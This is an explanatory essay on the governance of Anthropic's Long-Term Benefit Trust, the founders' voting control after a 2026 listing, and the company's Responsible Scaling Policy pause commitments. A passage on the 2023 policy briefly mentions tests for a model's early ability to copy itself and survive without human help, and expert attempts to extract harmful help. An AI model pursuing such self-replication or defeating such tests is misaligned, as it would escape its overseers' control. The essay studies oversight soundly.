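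The slow route should reduce wrongful reversals. Unlike OpenAI's old directors, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade a second group of people, who work with management and could tell the trustees if they had misunderstood something. But this route would be too slow for some problems that need an answer within days.

On paper, the trustees have better access to information than OpenAI's old board had. They may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. In its scaling policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic also promised to give them the results of its risk evaluations promptly. The Class T share entitles them to advance notice of some major decisions. In 2024 this included five calendar days' notice before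 shares carrying half or more of the voting power changed hands, which is very little time to replace directors.

For some period before the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (the founding document that a company files with the state) set an extra voting requirement for certain decisions, which were listed in an unpublished agreement with investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, describes the requirement as the vote of either the director whom investors elect or 61% of all directors. The trust's three directors made up 60% of the five-member board, so they could not have carried these decisions without one more vote. Dismissing the chief executive may have been one of these decisions, but outsiders cannot tell without the agreement. The certificate as amended in September 2026 no longer contains the requirement, though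 the agreement with investors may still give their director some special powers.

### How shareholders could override the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's terms. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders can change the terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew, but neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues specified the size of that majority.

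The threshold became public in June 2024 through the website AI Lab Watch, where Zach Stein-Perlman tracked AI companies' safety practices. He obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware and quoted the threshold in full in the site's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could meet it in two ways, both of which became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained its third seat.

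| Way of reaching the threshold | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |
| Or three separate votes, all of which must pass: | | |
| – founders' voting common shares | Majority | 75% |
| – Series A preferred shares (from the 2021 funding round) | Majority | 50% |
| – all other voting preferred shares | Majority | 75% |

The trust's own share does not count in the single vote. News reports and commentary tend to quote only 75% and 85%, which makes the clause look harder to use than it was. Suppose the founders held 40% of the votes, Series A investors 10%, later investors 40% and everyone else 10%. (The real split is not public.) Under the earlier rule, bare majorities of the first three groups, together just over 45% of the votes, would have been enough. Under the later rule, the minimum would be 30 + 5 + 30 = 65%. In both periods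 the founders could block the three-vote route, but they could block the single vote only if they held enough shares.

The timing also fits Anthropic's description poorly. The threshold in the certificate rose once, a year after the trust's power peaked, rather than in steps as that power grew. During that year, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board while the easier override still applied. Stein-Perlman said the description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate, but said it might refer to the trust agreement, which he had not seen.

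The certificate also required at least 75% of the board, or four directors out of five, to approve any change to the Class T terms. When the trust elected only one director, the other four could supply those votes. Once it elected three, at least two of its own directors had to agree. If the same rule applied to the seven-seat board that Anthropic had by 2026, on which the trust fills four seats, a change would need six votes, including at least three from the trust's directors. The trustees could remove any of them who seemed ready to agree. This protects the trust against changes to the certificate much more strongly than the shareholder threshold alone.

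It is less clear how far that protection reaches. In the September 2026 certificate, loops found nothing that would let shareholders override the trust. The certificate allows the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shares consent. The post concludes that any override must be in the trust agreement. This finding may reflect a change in the certificate or a different reading of it. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had noticed that one clause appeared to forbid the company to disempower the holder of the Class T share while another appeared to permit it. He suspected that he had misunderstood something, and neither he nor loops claims to be a lawyer.

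Morley and colleagues wrote that the certificate, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment procedures. If that remained true, the trust agreement probably contained the same 75% and 85% figures, but Anthropic had not published the agreement as of 7 October 2026. The terms changed again with the listing in November. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studied OpenAI's crisis with Reiter, told The Irish Times in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority.

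### The argument that the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman had started looking for the certificate because he doubted that the trust had any real power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024), he pointed out that Anthropic often cited the trust as a reason to expect responsible behaviour, but had never shown that it could do anything shareholders disliked. Shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and nobody outside the company knew how many of them would have to agree. A few large investors might be enough. He was also uneasy that the company and its shareholders could "enforce" the trust, which sounded like a way to control the trustees.

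He argued that shareholders would never have to use the override. Trustees who knew that investors could abolish the trust might avoid any decision that would provoke them, and this would look like harmony from outside. He also thought the secrecy suggested that the terms were weak, since publishing strong terms would do Anthropic little harm and make it look good. He accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the trustees went astray, and did not argue that the trust should have as much power as possible.

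Some of these worries have since eased. Israel said that Amazon and Google, by far the largest investors at the time, held no voting shares, so their holdings would not count towards a supermajority. The certificate later showed the thresholds and the board requirement. An outside adviser told Stein-Perlman that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. Stein-Perlman had not verified this, but it sounds right, since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue and somebody has to be able to. After trying to work out who held which shares, he tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable.

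Other readers doubted that the legal terms showed who held power over the company. One asked why Amazon and Google would invest billions in a company that a handful of outsiders could order to pause for months or years, and concluded that the investors must have the real power. Another replied that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything if the likely return is high, and may have thought a long pause improbable. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, despite that company's written warning, supports the reply.

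A more troubling possibility is that the trust could prevail legally and still be unable to control the company. One reader suggested that Anthropic's board might be powerless against its own managers and employees, whatever its relationship with shareholders. Nothing in the trust's design would stop staff from following a dismissed chief executive to a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, and requiring 85% of shareholders to override the trust doesn't protect against that.

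The argument from secrecy is weaker than the others. Private companies seldom publish agreements with their investors, and lawyers tend to advise against it whether the terms are good or bad. But few private companies ask the public to trust them because of such an agreement. Anthropic could have let an independent lawyer read it and publish an opinion, as Stein-Perlman proposed, with almost no loss of confidentiality.

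### Who filled the seats

The public can follow the trustees' appointments much more easily than their advice. The table lists the trust's directors in the order they joined. Anthropic has not said which director fills which seat, so their pairing with the dates in the second column is approximate.

| Trust's seat | Available from | Director | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023, as planned | Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent | Joined May 2024, left May 2026; seat still empty on 7 October 2026 |
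| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Joined May 2025 |
| Third | November 2024 | Probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official | Joined February 2026 |
| Fourth | After the board grew to seven seats | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis | Joined 14 April 2026 |

The trustees were slow to appoint directors. Kreps joined the board about eight months after the trust was due to elect its first director, and Hastings about ten months after it could elect a second. The trust was entitled to a majority from November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce that it had one until Narasimhan joined seventeen months later, in April 2026. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) noted that even then the company had publicly credited the trust with only three of the seven directors and did not name the fourth. Stein-Perlman guessed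 that the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, because a seat she held had passed to the trust in 2024 and the trustees had left her in it. By October, loops had instead identified Liddell by elimination.

That majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps announced on 22 May 2026 that he had stepped down, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest. His departure left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders: Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario, who is the chief executive, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so the directors elected by shareholders could prevail on most questions even if all three of the trust's directors objected. He would presumably have no tie-breaking vote on a motion to dismiss him, but a tie would still leave him in office.

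The trustees could have ended this at any time by electing a fourth director, and nobody has suggested that management stopped them. They may have been taking time to find a good candidate. But the default worked against them, because until they elected someone, the seat stayed empty and the person the board was supposed to supervise held the deciding vote.

The trust also had vacancies. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Neither had a successor until Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in June 2025. In January 2026 the terms of two more founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, ended, and the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme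 Court justice, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

Cuéllar left in August, after less than seven months, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei (Business Standard, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined in July, and on 21 October the trust added the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, which brought it to four trustees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Fortune). The trust appears never to have had all five trustees from December 2023 until then.

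Of the founding trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained. Self-selection had worked as designed, since the trustees found distinguished successors and no shareholder picked them. But none of the new trustees had worked mainly on AI safety, as Christiano had, so the trustees probably relied more on the company or outside advisers to judge whether a model was dangerous. Cuéllar's move also raises a question about independence, because a trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a senior job at the company, and the rules Anthropic has described do not mention a waiting period before taking one. Nobody has shown that this hope influenced Cuéllar, who may equally have taken the trust's concerns into management.

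### What the trustees may have influenced

Anthropic says the trustees advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said he would contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy.

The best-known claim about the trustees' influence is the Financial Times's report that they had some influence on Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and restricted them to defensive security work (Fortune, 2026).

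If the trustees did influence the restricted release, they did so without outvoting anybody, because Anthropic announced it on 7 April, a week before Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's directors a majority. The trustees must have relied on persuasion, perhaps helped by the knowledge that they could fill more seats whenever they chose. Anthropic may not have needed persuading, though. Dario Amodei was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and a company that releases a powerful hacking tool has plenty of its own reasons to be careful. The episode is some evidence that managers listened to the trustees, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

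No open disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management is known. The trustees may have been powerless, they may have persuaded management in private, or they may have agreed with it all along. The Ben & Jerry's board had private successes, but these were a poor guide to how the company's owner would behave when a dispute became expensive.

The appointments are more informative, because the trustees could make them alone. The long delays suggest that the trustees did not regard a majority as urgent, even while Anthropic was releasing increasingly capable models. They also chose experienced executives and a former government official rather than people known for challenging AI companies. Such directors may be well suited to telling a chief executive that he is wrong, since they have run or overseen large organisations. But the trustees may not have chosen freely. The certificate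 mentions an unpublished "Voting Agreement" that the trust seems to have joined, and loops raises the possibility that it obliges the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways.

Publishing that contract and the trust agreement would show who can legally override the trustees and whether the trustees are legally free to choose directors. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether four directors would vote to delay a profitable model against a founder's advice, or whether Anthropic's staff would accept the result.

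## Who can overrule or dissolve Anthropic's trust since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus, called an S-1, that discloses who will control it. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October and amended it before the sale. The trust kept its power to elect most of the board, but the seven founders gained a majority of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders. They can also end the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. The trust is therefore safer from outside investors than it was, but depends much more on the founders.

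### Five classes of share

The founders' majority was a late addition. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared Anthropic's seven drafts and found that the first had no special share for founders and left control with the trust. By late September, Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve such a share, following a model used at the software company Palantir, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

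The listed company has five classes of common stock. The table draws on NDTV Profit and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who read the S-1 closely.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors; generally no other votes | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
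| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | None |
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% of the company's general votes does not depend on how many shares they own. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the voting weight of the Class F share rises to keep the founders at 50.1%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. A majority usually decides, so any four founders can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, while Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. If the founders cannot form a majority, Founder LLC must generally split its votes in proportion to the Class A votes, which leaves the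 decision to the other shareholders.

The founders also own ordinary shares. After the sale, each had about 3.2% of the Class A stock, which carries 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote the same way, they have 50.1 + 7 × 1.6 = 61.3% of the vote on a general matter. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of such a vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no part in its decisions.

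The Class F share carries no power over the directors whom the trust elects, so founders with 61% of the general vote still cannot remove one of them. The trustees, in turn, cannot remove a founder from the board. Each side can overrule the other only by winning a vote among the directors, except that the founders can also end the trust.

### The seventh seat

The board has seven seats. Shareholders fill three in a general vote, so the founders effectively choose those directors. The trust fills the other four, but reports differ on how freely it can do so. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint all four. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders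 influence.

The two accounts are probably both right, with the Associated Press giving more detail. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus gives the trust's directors a majority of the authorised seats, which means four on a board of seven. Mowshowitz also counts a majority for the trust but calls one of its seats "trickier" than the others. Most likely, the trust has four seats and needs somebody else's agreement to fill one of them.

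That agreement probably has to come from the board's nominating and governance committee, which helps decide who may join the board. Nasdaq normally requires every member of such a committee to be an independent director, but it exempts a "controlled company", meaning one where a single holder can elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and that it has used the exemption to give a seat on the committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders.

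The right to refuse nominees for one of the seven board seats can deny the trust its majority. If the committee turns down every candidate, the seat stays empty and the board splits three to three, as it did after Jay Kreps left in May. An empty seat favours the founders, who also run the company day to day.

The trustees still have some leverage, because they can keep proposing candidates and can publicize a refusal, which would embarrass a company that advertises the trust to its customers and staff. The founders might also have good reasons to refuse a nominee, for instance if the person works with a competitor. But trustees who want the seat filled quickly will tend to nominate someone the founders already like.

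### Who must agree to end the trust

Under the new rule, NPR reports, ending the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. How hard that is depends on which shares count, which NPR does not specify.

If the Class F share counts, the shareholder vote is a formality, because seven founders who agree already direct 50.1% of it. Lawyers seldom write a condition that can never fail, so this reading is improbable. If only Class A shares count, the founders start with about 22% and need roughly 28 percentage points more, or just over a third of the shares that everyone else holds. (The 22% includes options and unvested stock, some of which may not carry votes yet.)

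The third possibility, that Class E shares count alongside Class A, fits the evidence best. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR much the same. Class E shares also exist only for votes on special matters, and ending the trust is an obvious candidate. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, described the shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

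The result then depends heavily on the number of Class E votes. Suppose that out of every 100 Class A votes, founders hold 22, employees 10 and outsiders 68 (only the founders' figure comes from the prospectus). If employees also have 40 Class E votes, the total is 140 and a majority is anything over 70. Founders and employees together have 72, so they could end the trust even if every outsider objected. If there are only 10 Class E votes, the total is 110 and the two groups have 42, so they need more than 13 outsider votes for a majority.

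The earlier rule required far more votes but gave no individual a veto. From November 2025 until the listing, shareholders could override the trust with 85% of all voting shares, or by winning three separate votes with 75% of the founders' shares, half of the first investors' shares and 75% of the later investors' shares. The comparison below assumes that the unpublished trust agreement used the same thresholds as the company's certificate.

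| Who objects to ending the trust | November 2025 to the listing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| One founder | Could not stop it alone, unless that founder held more than 15% of all votes | Can stop it |
| Two of the seven founders, if all seven hold equal shares | Could together block the founders' separate vote, because the other five held only 71% of the founders' shares and needed 75%; could not necessarily block the 85% vote | Either can stop it |
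| First investors, or later investors, voting as a group | Could block the route with three separate votes | Have no separate vote |
| Any group with just over 15% of all votes | Could block the 85% vote | Needs at least half of the votes that count |
| The trustees | Could not stop it | Apparently still cannot stop it |

Each founder therefore gained a veto, and the early investors lost the ones they had held as groups. The trustees had not held one. Outside investors who dislike the trust now face a stricter rule, because they can do nothing without all seven founders. The rule is looser in one important way for founders who dislike the trust, since they no longer need the consent of nearly everyone else. Jesse Fried's remark that the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority is therefore fair with respect to united founders, but not outside investors.

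The founders may still need the board's approval to change the Class T share. The old certificate required three-quarters of the directors to approve any such change, and Libnanews notes that the share still has its own conditions of amendment. If those conditions include the same vote, the trust's directors could stop the founders from rewriting the share's terms, though not necessarily from dissolving the trust that holds it.

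### One dispute, argued both ways

For example, Anthropic's managers might plan to release a new model in a week. The trust's directors might want three more months of safety tests, while the founders want to go ahead.

The directors vote first on whether to delay the release. If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors vote together, the board orders the delay by four votes to three. If one of those seats is empty, the vote is three to three, the motion fails and the release goes ahead. Before the listing, the chief executive could also break ties, but he would not need to here because a tied motion already fails. If the seventh director sides with the founders, who helped to approve that person, the motion fails by three votes to four.

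Founders who lose a board vote by four to three cannot use their 50.1% to reverse the decision, because it belongs to the board and the Class F share carries no power over the trust's directors. They can ask the trustees to replace one of the four. If the trustees refuse, the founders can try to end the trust, but a single founder who thinks the tests are worthwhile can stop them. Even if all seven agree, a public company needs weeks to give notice of a shareholder vote and hold it. If they won, the trust would lose its seats and the founders could presumably use the Class F share to fill them, but most of the three months would have passed by then.

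Dissolving the trust is therefore a clumsy way to contest a single delay, but a serious threat in a long dispute. Trustees who expect the founders and staff to unite against them may avoid some disputes, or choose directors whom those groups will accept. Zach Stein-Perlman made this point about the old override. It is stronger now because the people who can threaten dissolution work in the same building and already agree on most things.

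The four directors would also depend on the founders to carry out the delay, since the founders include the company's chief executive, president, chief science officer, chief compute officer and chief architect. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the same four votes, but staff might then follow him elsewhere, which is the danger that defeated OpenAI's board.

If the founders instead wanted the three months of tests and the trust's directors wanted to release, the formal rules would be the same, but the founders' position would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

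| Situation | Trust's directors want a delay | Founders want a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Four trust directors vote together | The board orders a delay, 4–3 | The board orders a release, 4–3, and managers may resist |
| One trust seat is empty | 3–3, and the release goes ahead | 3–3, and managers can keep testing |
| Seventh director joins the founders | The release goes ahead, 4–3 | The delay stands, 4–3 |
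| Founders try to end the trust | Outside shareholders may welcome a faster release | Outside shareholders may resist a costly delay |

The founders are stronger because managers can hold a model back by not finishing the work. A board can order a release, but it cannot easily judge whether engineers who ask for another month of tests need it. If the founders have to go to the shareholders, they are weaker, because they would be asking investors to remove the trust so that the company could earn less for a while, and they would need the employees' votes even more.

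The new rule is thus easier to use against caution than in favour of it, although Anthropic created the trust to guard against haste. The rule could still be used in favour of caution. The trust's directors in October were heads or former heads of large organisations, none of them known as a critic of AI, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". Some of the founders have worried about dangerous AI since before any of those directors joined the board.

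### Whether employees would side with the founders

Tallarita described almost the same hypothetical dispute to NPR, over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months. He said founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He also expects the share price to fall when a safety decision hurts profits, which would give investors a reason to press the company.

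Employees have a financial reason to join such an alliance. NPR puts the equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, and each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so much new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". OpenAI's staff were expecting a share sale when they demanded Sam Altman's return, and the sums at Anthropic are far larger.

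The trustees own no shares and are free of this pressure, but the trust's directors are not entirely free of it. Reed Hastings held 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, according to Financial Express. Hastings would not profit personally from the fund's investment, but a long delay would reduce what the fund could give.

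However, Mowshowitz reports that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. People who give away much of their fortune have shown that they care about something besides it, and they will have more say than colleagues who keep everything. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. These pledges weaken the selfish motive for a quick release, but a financial motive remains because a higher share price also makes the gifts larger. A donor who believes the money will save many lives may be even less willing to see the price fall.

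Kreps also pointed out that many people joined Anthropic because of its emphasis on safety. Such employees might refuse to help the founders remove the trust. They may be able to save it quietly by withholding their votes, whereas OpenAI's employees had no vote and could influence the board only by threatening to leave. Whether Anthropic's employees would do this depends on the dispute and on what they know about it, and they will usually hear from the company's managers before they hear from the trustees.

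Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model for several months, but that they felt ahead of their rivals at the time. A delay costs less when no competitor can take the customers, so the episode is a poor guide to how they would act in a closer race, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Kreps told the Associated Press that the "real test" will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Neither the trust nor the founders' new powers had faced that test by the time of the listing.

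### The company's case for flexibility

Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's filing calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without the Class F share, investors who cared only about profit could have elected the other three directors and voted on everything else. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic told investors the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or takeover. The company treats this as part of its purpose because it has long worried that authoritarian or hostile owners could gain control of advanced AI.

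Anthropic also planned for the Class T share to go away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing quoted by KSL. Even if someone with no duty to the mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

There is a good argument for being able to overrule or dissolve the trust. It is untried, its members choose their own successors, and nobody can be sure that trustees in 2040 will understand AI or keep their independence. Collingridge would have wanted a way to correct the arrangement if they don't. But Anthropic has given that power to the people the trust is supposed to check. The founders will be most tempted to end the trust when it blocks them, and they may not be the best judges of whether it was right to.

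The requirement that all seven agree is some protection, and its value depends on how independently they think. Suppose that if the trust has gone badly wrong, each founder would vote to end it with probability 0.95, and if it is working well, each would still do so with probability 0.7, because it annoys them. If they decide independently, all seven agree with probability

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 when the trust is bad, and 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08 when it is good.

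These are the founders' contributions to q, the chance that a reversal mechanism removes a bad arrangement, and r, the chance that it removes a good one. If the seven founders vote independently, requiring unanimity makes the first more than eight times the second. If they always vote as a group, the figures stay at 0.95 and 0.7, and the ratio falls below 1.4. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and were still together when the company listed, and two of them are siblings. They probably behave more like a group than like seven independent judges, though one determined dissenter would be enough to save the trust.

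The company's promise to serve a public purpose offers less protection than the trust does, because the public cannot sue to enforce that promise. Without the trust, the company would still have its stated mission, but nobody outside management would have the job of appointing directors to serve that mission.

### When most of the founders have left

The Class F share has no expiry date, but it ends if too few founders remain. Founders must keep a minimum number of shares to stay eligible. If fewer than three are eligible for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The founders' majority would therefore last at least 540 days after the number of eligible founders first fell below three. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the Class F share. The employees' Class E shares expire when that share ends.

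This works like a sunset clause triggered by an event, so the founders' majority lapses by default, without a vote. The trigger could be decades away, since four of the seven founders can leave without setting it off. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and notes that the share will probably outlast the period in which the company expects AI to transform the world.

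After that, Class A shareholders would elect the three directors outside the trust's control and decide general matters. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only one group a year. A hostile buyer could elect at most three of the seven directors while the trust existed, and would need two annual elections to win a majority if it did not. Staggered boards make directors less responsive to shareholders. Large American companies have mostly abandoned them for that reason, but Anthropic wants that effect.

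If the Class T share is still in place, the trustees keep their appointments and become the most powerful people in the company's governance. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That would finally carry out the 2023 design, in which the trust was to elect a majority of the board and no founder held a special share. It would also bring about the danger Fried and Reiter describe, in which unfamiliar successors inherit great power with little to restrain them.

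It is unclear how anyone could then end the trust. If the rule still required the consent of seven named people, some of them retired or dead, the trust might become impossible to dissolve. If it required the consent of only the remaining founders, one or two people could hold the veto. Once they left, no founder could block dissolution, and a simple majority of shareholders might be enough.

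## Company promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees could correct their companies only by opposing people they worked with in the middle of a dispute. A developer that makes a pause commitment tries to settle the matter earlier, by promising to stop training or releasing models under stated conditions while it still gives up little by promising. Anthropic made the best-known such promise in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work anyway, which provides a rough test of how much written promises contribute to pauses.

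### How the 2023 pledge worked

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real power to cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what was already possible using search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

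Level 3 required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model, because a stolen copy would be dangerous even if the company never released it. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model. For example, experts had to try for many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject to get harmful help from it, without success. If Anthropic learned to build stronger models faster than it could build these safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

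A developer can pass a threshold without noticing, since it learns what a model can do only by testing it. Anthropic therefore promised to run tests every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods.) Anthropic also designed the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. Suppose that level 3 begins at 600 units, so the warning begins at 100. A model that narrowly avoids the warning at 99 units is tested again by 396 units at the latest, and that test triggers the warning. Reaching level 3 would still take about 1.5 times as much effective compute, so training can continue while the evaluators finish.

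If the tests gave a warning and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic had to stop training and check whether the tests had been too sensitive. If they had, it could write better ones, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to level 3, training could not resume until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company had to lock down the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of information security would consider deleting them.

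This was a strong reversal mechanism on most of the five parts. The trigger was a test result, and training stayed stopped by default. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with older models during one. The board and the trust would be informed by the test results and a quarterly report from the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff.

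The weak part of the promise was that Anthropic itself ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the rule. It announced in 2023 that the board had approved the policy and could change it after consulting the trust, which had no veto. The company had to publish a change before acting on it. It also described one emergency that might justify loosening the policy substantially, in which a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was racing towards a global catastrophe. Even then, it would loosen the policy only in consultation with governments.

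### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times while the pledge was in force. In October 2024 it reported some small failures to follow its own rules (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one subject it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The revised policy extended the three-month interval to six months. It also dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet measure one with confidence. In March 2025 Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff.

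Each change had a plausible reason. Teams that had to test every three months had less time to improve their tests, and Anthropic argued that theft by a few skilled employees added little to the dangers that level 3 was meant to address. Some revisions also made the policy stricter, such as one that added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. A rule written in 2023 about models that did not yet exist was bound to need correcting. But when a company misses a requirement and then relaxes it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the company is fixing a flawed rule or excusing its failure to comply.

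### What version 3.0 changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are still demanding, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

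| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic stops training or delays release | Anthropic describes the risk in a public report and explains whether the benefits justify it; it must delay only in two situations |
| If rivals' models are dangerous too | This is no excuse for Anthropic's models to be dangerous | Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to the danger |
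| Who can approve going ahead without them | Nobody, unless the board first amends the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if the argument about rivals plays a major role |
| Who can amend the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In version 3.0 this meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The first situation is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That duty ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, in which case Anthropic must delay until its own are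 at least as good. If a competitor merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, the company promises a significant effort to copy it but not necessarily a delay.

These conditions do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, though Anthropic gives that prospect as its reason for the change. They also place the burden of proof on the case for delay, because Anthropic has no duty to wait without clear evidence about its rivals' secret projects, which a company seldom has.

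Anthropic has since revised the conditions. In April it stated that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of 8 July 2026, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This expresses an intention but sets no condition that would require a pause. The same version narrows the definition of a highly capable model. The threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

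### The reasons and the objections

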